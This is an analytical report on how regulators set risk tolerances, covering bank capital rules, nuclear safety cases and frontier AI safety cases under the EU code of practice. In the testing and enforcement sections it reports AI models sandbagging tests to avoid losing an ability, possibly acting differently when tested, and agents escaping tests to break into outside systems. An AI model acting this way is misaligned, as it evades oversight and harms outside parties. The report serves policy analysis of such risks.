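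RBNZ acknowledged that two of the experts had explicitly advised against the debt option. It called the decision "finely balanced" and said that most countries use such debt. It also argued that converting the debt would be less likely to alarm markets in New Zealand, where parent companies, rather than outside investors, would hold it. This argument addresses the worry about panic better than the one about Australian resistance.

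RBNZ also departed from the experts' advice by leaving the trigger to its own discretion. All three reports had favoured keeping or increasing a planned 1.5% buffer that RBNZ could release in a downturn, but RBNZ set it at 1%. It did keep its limits on how far large banks can use their own models to reduce their requirements, as Vickers had recommended.

The experts also disagreed with some of RBNZ's premises. Vickers and Beck both judged that the world had become riskier since 2019. RBNZ wrote in the consultation paper that, in hindsight, extreme events looked more likely than it had thought in 2019, but it left the model's inputs unchanged because it saw no material change in overall risk.

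#### Who should choose the appetite

Vickers found it unclear what a "greater risk appetite" would involve, since the 2019 analysis had included no risk aversion for RBNZ to reduce. Beck wondered whether the change was "politically driven". He preferred to leave the decision with an independent body, because politicians gain from cheaper loans before the next election, while a crisis may come long after they have left office. Carletti and Bruno noted that the government has a claim to decide because it pays for a rescue, and they asked for clarity about who was responsible.

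New Zealand's arrangement makes this hard to establish. RBNZ's board made the decision to accept more risk. The minister did not order it, but she had already told RBNZ to pay more attention to competition. A numerical tolerance would have shown how far the board moved in response. Responsibility for the decision may also shift again, because RBNZ reported in *Reserve Bank welcomes Government response to FEC banking inquiry* (2025) that it had set up a Financial Policy Committee to make key decisions on financial stability.

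### Whether an outsider could tell if the appetite had been exceeded

RBNZ stopped publishing a tolerance, but its model still calculates probabilities. The cost-benefit analysis multiplies the chance of each kind of crisis by its cost, without giving the chance for either. A reader can estimate them from one of RBNZ's own tests:

- When RBNZ lowers the cost of a milder crisis from 20% of GDP to 15%, the added yearly cost of crises falls from 0.15% of GDP to 0.11%. The difference of 0.04% must be 5% of GDP multiplied by the chance of a milder crisis, so that chance is about 0.8% a year.
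- Crises cost an expected 0.32% of GDP a year under the 2019 plan, and so about 0.47% under the new rules. Milder crises account for 0.8% × 20%, or 0.16%. The other 0.31%, divided by 63%, gives a chance of a large crisis of about 0.5% a year.

By RBNZ's model, the chance of a large crisis is still about 1 in 200 a year. But the chance of a shock that uses up all the largest banks' shareholder capital, whether or not the new debt is then enough to rescue them, has risen from 0.5% to about 1.3% a year, or once in roughly 75 years. Over 30 years, the chance of such a shock has risen from 14% to 32%. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

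The same figures imply that the entire net benefit would disappear if the new debt failed in about a third of the crises it was meant to contain and those crises then cost 63% of GDP. RBNZ's final analysis does not include a test of this kind. Both of its tests of crisis costs lowered the assumed cost, although RBNZ noted that the average estimate in one group of studies was 98% of GDP.

RBNZ published the experts' reports and, according to its page on the review, several board papers. Outsiders can also see whether each bank meets its capital ratio. RBNZ plans to report every two years on the effects of the new rules, probably from 2028, but the measures it lists are mainly about costs, such as lending rates and bank profits. Its stress tests and stability reports will cover risk, but there will be no stated limit to compare the results with.

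None of this would reveal a breach of the appetite. RBNZ wrote that the expected cost of crises would rise but "still remain within our risk appetite", and no evidence could prove that wrong. According to the consultation paper, the "zero-failure" wording comes from a 2022 policy statement, when the stricter 2019 plan was still in force. The same words have therefore described two sets of rules. On the estimate above, the chance of losing all the largest banks' shareholder capital is more than twice as high under one as under the other.

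The old number was also hard to verify. A regulator would need about 600 years without a collapse to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below 1 in 200. In practice, the number gave critics a standard for argument. They could ask whether a given amount of capital corresponded to 1 in 200, which inputs the answer depended on, and whether the protection was worth the cost. Under the new wording, they can still argue about costs and benefits, but they first have to work out the probabilities themselves.

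The words distinguish the failure of one firm from damage to the whole system, which a single probability could not do. RBNZ could have kept that distinction by using figures it already had to set one limit for milder crises and a stricter one for large crises. An AI regulator with the power to shut down a dangerous model would face a similar choice, since that power might make some incidents less harmful without making them rarer.

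## How regulators decide whether to accept a safety case

A regulator that has set a limit must still decide whether a particular firm is within it. A bank supervisor can check a capital ratio against the bank's accounts, but a nuclear regulator cannot look up the chance of a reactor accident. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and health services have since used them too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their plans for managing the risks of frontier models.

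### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator's current guide for its inspectors, describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement the company must show to be true, such as that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a laboratory test might show that fuel rods survive a certain temperature, but this result supports the claim only if the company can argue that no foreseeable fault would make them hotter.

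The company that runs the plant writes the safety case and remains legally responsible for it, even if contractors do much of the work. Its licence requires an "adequate" case, and ONR's inspectors judge whether the company has produced one. They may not insist on a particular layout or notation. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* notes that a court may ultimately decide whether a company has met its legal duty.

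The company needs a valid case for each stage of the plant's life, from design to dismantling, and must show how it will control each danger before that danger exists. The case also sets operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements, which inspectors can check on site. ONR normally expects a full review at least every ten years. An AI regulator would need reviews far more often, because developers can release several models in a year.

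### The nuclear regulator's numbers

ONR turned HSE's limits on tolerable risk into nine numerical targets, most of which have two values, a basic safety level and a basic safety objective. ONR considers a risk unacceptable if it is above the basic safety level. Inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once the risk is below the basic safety objective, although the company's ALARP duty still applies. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision published in July, includes these figures for accidents.

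| Event | Basic safety level, per year | Basic safety objective, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from an accident kills a particular person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Someone off site receives 0.1 to 1 millisievert | Once | 1 in 100 |
| Someone off site receives more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Radiation from an accident kills 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

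ONR's limit for 100 deaths is strict by British standards. HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the limit halves each time the number of deaths doubles, that gives 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, ten times ONR's figure. ONR also counts people who die of cancer years later.

Apart from the legal limits on radiation dose, the targets are policy, not law. ONR will closely examine a plant that exceeds a basic safety level and will consider shutting it down. But ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) allows a plant to keep operating above the level if the company has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Some nuclear waste stores need this exception because the waste would remain hazardous even if the store shut down.

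#### Numbers and engineering judgement

Inspectors start with the engineering. They prefer a design that avoids a hazard to one that controls it, and automatic protection to protection that depends on an operator. For a complex plant they also expect a probabilistic risk assessment, as American regulators use, and they want the company to use it to find weaknesses as well as to compare totals with the targets. Inspectors could therefore question a plant that meets every numerical target if, for example, it relies on a person to close a valve that a machine could close.

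This caution is partly because the numbers are rough. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of other hazardous industries, warns that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. ONR expects companies to allow for uncertainty by making cautious assumptions and several independent arguments, so that one mistake does not undermine the whole case. Overly cautious assumptions can also mislead. If a company assumes that every precaution would fail in a severe accident, it may wrongly conclude that no further precaution is worth its cost.

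In the final decision, ONR inspectors first judge whether the company has met its legal duty. If it has not, they consider the size of the shortfall, the company's record, and wider effects such as added risk at another site. ONR may still grant permission if refusing would be disproportionate. It records the legal judgement separately from the other factors, so a later reviewer can see whether an inspector thought the plant met the legal standard or allowed it to run for another reason.

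ONR does not use this numerical framework for security. It reasons that an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately, which does not suit numerical estimates of risk, so it judges threats, targets and possible consequences qualitatively. The US nuclear regulator also left sabotage out of its safety goals, so an AI regulator that wanted a numerical limit on deliberate misuse could not borrow one from either agency.

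### The call for simpler safety cases

Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. In nuclear power, Fingleton recommended in 2025 that companies and regulators shorten safety cases and return them to their original purpose of helping operators run a plant safely.

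ONR replaced two older guides with one in June 2026, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). Its chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, said in S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) that the reset would also require regulators and companies to change their mindset. New guidance alone may not achieve that, because a company that fears rejection has good reason to add pages to its safety case. Companies that use AI to draft safety cases can also add pages more easily. ONR now expects companies to disclose where they have used AI.

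The draft principles also rename the basic safety objectives "regulatory focus levels". This answers Fingleton's complaint that companies were designing to meet the objectives. ONR (2026) explained that the levels are not targets for companies.

For routine radiation, ONR proposed a larger change. It would raise the level below which inspectors stop asking for improvements from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for a person outside the site. ONR cited the doses people might receive around nuclear sites and how accurately those doses can be measured. Under the standard cancer model, 0.1 millisieverts adds a risk of death of about 5 in a million. That is about five times HSE's line for broadly acceptable risk, which the draft still gives as 1 in a million. ONR said it would update the risk framework once the government's expert panel on tolerable risk had reported.

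### How the Nimrod safety case failed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The design had put fuel and heat dangerously close together for decades, and the safety case was the best chance to notice this danger. But BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's team failed to manage the work properly, and QinetiQ endorsed it without adequate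 checks.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He also blamed the ministry for letting cost cuts and reorganisation distract it from airworthiness. He wanted to replace safety cases with short "risk cases", written by the people who operate the equipment, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected the idea.

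An appendix to ONR's guide for inspectors describes what went wrong with one safety case. The case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, but none of them seriously tried to prove it wrong. An AI regulator could guard against this by paying a separate team to find flaws in a developer's argument, and by rejecting any case that leaves serious hazards unresolved.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

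The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published several outlines and templates. The institute cannot block a release, so no British official yet has to accept or reject a developer's safety case.

One of the main academic proposals, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). Another, by Clymer and colleagues in 2024, sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types: that a model is unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, that it can be trusted not to, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

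#### An argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument in detail. Staff at the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote the paper. The argument's top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides attacks into familiar and novel kinds, then breaks the claim about familiar attacks into claims narrow enough for test results to support.

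| What the developer claims | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not help people carry out familiar attacks | A list of the easiest ways it could help, checked by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| It cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, with scores from people of known skill for comparison | Developers may choose exercises that the model does badly on |
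| The tests brought out its full ability | Added tools, extra training on the task, repeated attempts and independent review | Attackers may have better data or techniques |
| It scored below the threshold | Test results and a second analysis | The testers may have made mistakes |

The developer cannot test for novel attacks in the same way, so it has to promise to watch for them, revise the case if one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. Developers also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

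The template assumes that a model which cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That may be wrong because AI abilities are uneven. A model might fail an exercise that an apprentice finds simple yet spot a flaw that experts have missed. Inability arguments also stop being valid as models improve. The strongest models of late 2026 are too capable for this argument to be credible, so their developers would have to rely mainly on safeguards. The argument could still suit smaller models.

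#### What a regulator might require

Goemans and colleagues leave someone outside the safety case to define "unacceptable". They stated their threshold in words because they thought a number would imply more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. A regulator would have to define the term before it could accept the case. It could specify, for instance, that no more than one in 20 non-experts using the model may complete an exercise that apprentices usually complete. That would be a threshold for capability rather than risk, but the regulator and the developer could both tell whether the model had met it.

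The regulator should also choose some of the exercises itself and keep them secret until the test. It would need scores from real non-experts and apprentices, and an independent team with enough time and access to get the best performance out of the model. A result just under the threshold should not be enough, since a better technique might appear a month after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds for this reason.

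To prepare for novel attacks, a regulator could ask the developer to rehearse an emergency shutdown and report how long it took. Acceptance of the safety case could lapse if the developer gave the model new tools, retrained it or released it for download. Like the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the regulator could also ask for a second line of argument, such as evidence that filters block most requests for help with hacking.

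#### Whether AI developers have misunderstood the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, object that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in tests. An AI developer could likewise show how it chose its training data and methods to limit dangerous abilities. They also found that the cyber template gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

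The criticism of the missing argument seems right, because a plan to monitor for attacks shows that the developer might notice one, but does not show that the model "poses no risk" of one. The comparison with aircraft is less exact. An engineer can usually explain how a stronger part makes an engine safer, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect behaviour, so they depend more on testing than aircraft makers do. Goemans and colleagues chose to focus on release, and agreed that developers also need to give assurances at earlier stages, such as before training.

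### How much testing can prove

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing a safety test on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a model with that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

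*n* ≈ 3/*p*, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate the tester can rule out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 or more |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more |
| 3 million | 1 in a million or more |

If the tester sees one failure, it takes about 47,000 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A computer can easily run 30,000 short tests, but experiments with people take much longer. If each volunteer needed a day to attempt a cyberattack with the model's help, 30,000 trials would take one supervisor about 130 working years.

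The rate is also per trial, not per year. If criminals made 100,000 attempts a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about ten successes a year. Estimating the harm from those successes requires a separate model.

#### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats the tests as a random sample of how people will use the model, but attackers try one wording after another until something works. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who succeeds can reuse the wording and share it, so the failure rate for the next attacker could be close to 100%.

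Trials may also be less independent than they look. If a developer runs 600 slightly different versions of each of 50 exercises, it has 30,000 results, but the versions of one exercise may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the developer has 50 independent trials and can rule out only failure rates of about 6% or more. The results become less relevant once the developer updates the model or users connect it to new tools.

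A more basic problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, it could pass 3 million trials and still fail in ordinary use. Goemans and colleagues discuss a related problem, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. In November 2024 they thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. A month later, the research group Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given wrong answers on arithmetic tests after reading that high scores would lead to its arithmetic ability being removed.

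Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of successful attacks, which would make it hard for the model to keep hiding the skill. But they acknowledge this could fail if the examples are poor or the model has found another method the testers have not thought of. More trials of the same kind would not help, so a regulator would need different evidence, such as comparisons between test results and behaviour in real use.

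### Putting a confidence figure on the whole argument

A developer might claim that the chance of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000 a year, but a regulator also needs to know how likely the argument behind that figure is to be sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine, and the forecasting may be 95% reliable, meaning that past forecasts show such predictions are right 95% of the time.

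They tried to calculate such a figure for a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which have to be true. They used two methods:

- **Multiplying confidence:** if the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven figures. At 95% each, the total is only 0.95^7, or about 70%.
- **Adding doubts:** the doubt about the whole is at most the sum of the seven doubts, even if they are related. At 5% each, the total doubt could be as high as 35%.

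By either method, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. A complete safety case would require even more confidence in each component, about 99.9% if it had 50.

A developer might strengthen a safety case by giving two independent arguments for the same claim. If each had an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both were wrong would be 20% × 20%, or 4%. The benefit would largely disappear if the arguments shared a mistake, just as one flood can disable every backup generator at a nuclear plant. For example, an argument based on the model failing hacking tests and another based on requests being blocked might both be wrong if the model recognised that it was being tested.

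It is also unclear where the component figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They argue that this would be easier to reproduce and inspect than human judgement. However, a reproducible answer can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

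In 2017, NASA safety engineers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods of calculating confidence in a safety case and showed that they could produce implausible results. They wanted more evidence that the methods worked before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Barrett and colleagues accept that credible figures are very hard to obtain, but argue that trying to estimate them improves a safety case by revealing which doubts matter most. They also want people from outside the company to search for flaws.

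Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more broadly to safety cases, with or without numbers. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to cases written only to justify a release. The Nimrod safety case partly supports Greenblatt's view, because the people who wrote it set out to confirm a conclusion they already held. Requiring developers to publish the evidence against their own case would reduce that danger.

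Even a rough confidence figure can show a regulator when a claimed risk is too low to believe. Suppose a developer's argument has a 95% chance of being sound, in which case the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 = about 1 in 1,700 a year

Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer cut the risk claimed in the safety case tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, the overall risk would fall only to about 1 in 2,000. Raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would reduce the overall risk to about 1 in 5,000. In this example, the regulator should ask for better evidence before it asks for a lower risk estimate.

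## The EU code for general-purpose AI: acceptance criteria written by the companies

A regulator cannot accept or reject a safety case until somebody has decided how much risk is too much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no limit itself and leaves that decision to the companies that sign it. Each company must state what risk it will accept from its own models, justify its answer, and hold back any model that exceeds that level.

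### The code's legal standing

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not set an acceptable level. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

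*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show that its own approach is good enough. The code affects these companies too because, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission uses it when assessing the alternatives. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the code and still broken the law.

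### How a company decides what is acceptable

Commitment 4 contains the rules for accepting a risk. A company starts by dividing each risk into tiers according to what a model can do. For biological weapons, a lower tier might cover a model that helps a trained biologist, and a higher tier one that helps a beginner. The tiers must be measurable. The company may also use other measures, such as an estimate of the risk itself. It must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

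At least one of the tiers must be one the model has not yet reached. The company therefore has to describe the next level of danger before a model reaches it, outline the safeguards that level would require, and estimate when it will have such a model. Without this rule, a company could wait for the test results and set its first tier just above them.

A company could still change its acceptance criteria later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework, the document in which a company explains how it manages severe risks. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, published that August. Companies that have signed the code must record and explain each change to their frameworks, which makes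 such changes more visible but does not forbid them.

Next, the company must describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable. Reaching a high tier does not by itself rule out a release. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to help beginners make a weapon is acceptable if filters block nearly all requests for that help.

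#### The safety margin

The company must leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to take account of possible errors about the source of the risk, the assessment of it, and the safeguards against it. Suppose a company decides that no more than 5% of non-experts may be able to complete a dangerous exercise with its model's help. In tests without filters, 20% succeed. Filters stop nine out of ten of those, which leaves 2%. Each kind of error would raise that figure:

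- New tools make the model a third more useful after release: 2.7%
- The testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the true rate without filters is 30%: 3%
- Attackers get past the filters twice as often as the testers did: 4%

The model stays under the limit if only one of these happens, but if all three happen, the rate is 8%, which is over the limit. The code requires an "appropriate" margin that considers all three kinds of error, but it does not specify the margin's size or whether a company must assume that the errors occur together.

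#### The duty not to proceed

A company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Where necessary it must also delay, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duty is strong as written, but it depends on the company's own judgement, so a company with a high tolerance for risk would rarely have to stop.

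Measure 3.4 also requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. Samwald and colleagues allow these estimates to be entirely in words, and give "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an example. Two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. The company must consider its estimates when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but no rule specifies which estimates make a risk unacceptable.

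### What the code leaves open

Set against the seven parts of a complete tolerance, the code covers the following.

| Part | What the code settles |
|---|---|
| Harm | Four compulsory risks, plus any others the company identifies |
| Severity | The company must estimate it, but there is no maximum |
| Probability | The company must estimate it, in words if it prefers, but there is no maximum |
| Period | None |
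| People exposed | Society at large, with no limit for any one person |
| Unit covered | Each model separately |
| Confidence | A safety margin of no fixed size |

The code applies to each model separately, so total risk can grow with the number of models even if every company meets its own criteria.

The tiers are surrogates for harm. As with the surrogates that nuclear regulators use, the link between the measurement and the harm may be wrong or may change. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model in a certain tier gives each a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1 in 100 a year. If cheaper laboratory equipment then leads 500 people a year to try, the chance rises to about 1 in 20, although the model's test scores have not changed. The code requires companies to gather information about the outside world as well as the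 model, but in 2025, ten of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less for monitoring changes of this kind.

### The case for letting companies choose

The main defence of the code is that the science is young. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". If the Commission set a probability limit now, nobody could reliably measure whether a model was within it. The numeric limits that academics have proposed face the same problem.

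A flexible rule can also become stricter without anyone rewriting it. The code generally expects companies to use the best methods available, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. A company may also use a different method if it can show the result is at least as safe. An AI company that has signed the code does not have to wait for a regulator to approve its targets, unlike applicants for new US reactors, who may also propose their own measures of risk.

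Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that expecting regulators to set fixed safety standards is overly optimistic while the technology moves so fast. This is a good argument against fixing a test score, which can be out of date within months. It is a weaker argument against fixing a limit on harm, because a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths means the same thing whichever model causes them.

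### The case against

The company that profits from releasing a model also decides how much danger other people should bear from it. In Britain, HSE set the limits on industrial risk itself and consulted the public about them. Immature science is only a partial defence of letting companies decide, because how much risk to accept is mostly a question of values. A company could state today the highest yearly chance of a thousand deaths it would accept, even if it could not yet prove that its models were below that limit.

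Companies also choose very different limits. xAI's framework covered attacks causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would be far above xAI's limit but below OpenAI's. People in the EU face the risk from both companies' models, and neither company has said what probability of such an attack it would accept.

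Competition can weaken the limits further. In the 2025 versions, both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Similarly, the code does not require a company to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download. This reasoning is sensible for any single model, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

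Martino Lena complains that companies present value judgements as technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, the model sometimes refused to try a task, so its ability was unclear. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. This was cautious, because it treated the model as more dangerous than the tests had shown, but another company could have counted them as failures and reported a much safer-looking model. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. It relied mainly on the model being well behaved and said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring.

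She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where companies must make such judgements, and require each company to explain what it chose and why. The office could then see which companies were outliers. This would make tolerances easier to compare, but if every company chose a high one, none would stand out.

### Testing one company's threshold against the code

OpenAI, which signed the code in 2025, has one of the few numerical thresholds in the industry. It applies to models that speed up AI research, which could produce new systems faster than people can learn to control them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a model crosses the threshold if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step between its earlier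 models o1 and o3. If that step took 20 weeks, the threshold would be four weeks.

| The code's test | What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tier describe a capability? | How fast AI can improve AI | Pass |
| Can anyone measure it? | A fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Partial pass, because people may disagree about what counts as equal progress |
| Is it still ahead of the model? | OpenAI's models were below it in 2025 | Pass at that time |
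| Is it clear what happens at this tier? | OpenAI will "halt further development" | Partial pass, because this does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Does the company justify why the risk is acceptable? | A definition of severe harm, with no probability | Weak, because OpenAI did not show why a fifth is the right speed |

The safety margin is harder to apply. OpenAI could confirm that it had crossed this threshold only after several months of very rapid progress. Three months at five times the 2024 speed equals 15 months at the old rate, so by then the company might have much more capable models than the one that first reached the threshold. A useful margin would need an earlier trigger, such as a single month of progress at three times the 2024 speed. OpenAI's framework did include earlier warning signs, but without numbers.

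This threshold is much more specific than the "meaningful uplift" that many companies use. An inspector could check how fast OpenAI's research was going, but still couldn't determine whether stopping at that speed would keep the chance of a disaster low enough. Companies often revise these documents, so OpenAI may have changed the wording since 2025.

### How researchers graded the companies

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades 12 companies' public frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company scored 0% on a criterion it had not mentioned and 100% if it had met the highest standard. One researcher gave most of the first scores, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a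 median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta scored 75% on one part of this because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as large-scale fraud causing widespread economic damage. Its total was low because, like every other company, it did not say how likely those outcomes could be before it would stop. No company described a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice or the public's views.

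Google DeepMind went further and declined to set a tolerance for one type of risk. It set thresholds for models that might act against their developers' wishes, but called them exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". The code requires such criteria for loss of control, so the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for more if Google gave it the same text.

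A company could get a low grade from SaferAI and still comply with the code, because SaferAI wanted a probability combined with a severity, while the code accepts a description in words. The benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, who described it as an aspiration. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

SaferAI graded what companies had written without checking what they did, so a careless company could score well by making promises, while a careful one would score badly if its document was short. A company also got credit for having a threshold, even one that was far too high. The grades are already dated, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted version of their frameworks, which may contain more than the public one.

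### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office does not appear to have stated what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8 with a checklist for companies. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It is unclear whether the Commission has produced anything similar for Commitment 4, where companies have much more freedom and outsiders need an explanation more.

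The office began enforcement with formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included how companies prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not mention how companies decide what risk is acceptable.

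The office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer, in which the companies' AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. It did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how both companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

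These questions bear more directly on how much risk the companies tolerate. Under the code, a company has reason to review its whole framework after a serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had judged the risk of an escape acceptable before the tests, and on what grounds. As of 6 December, it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

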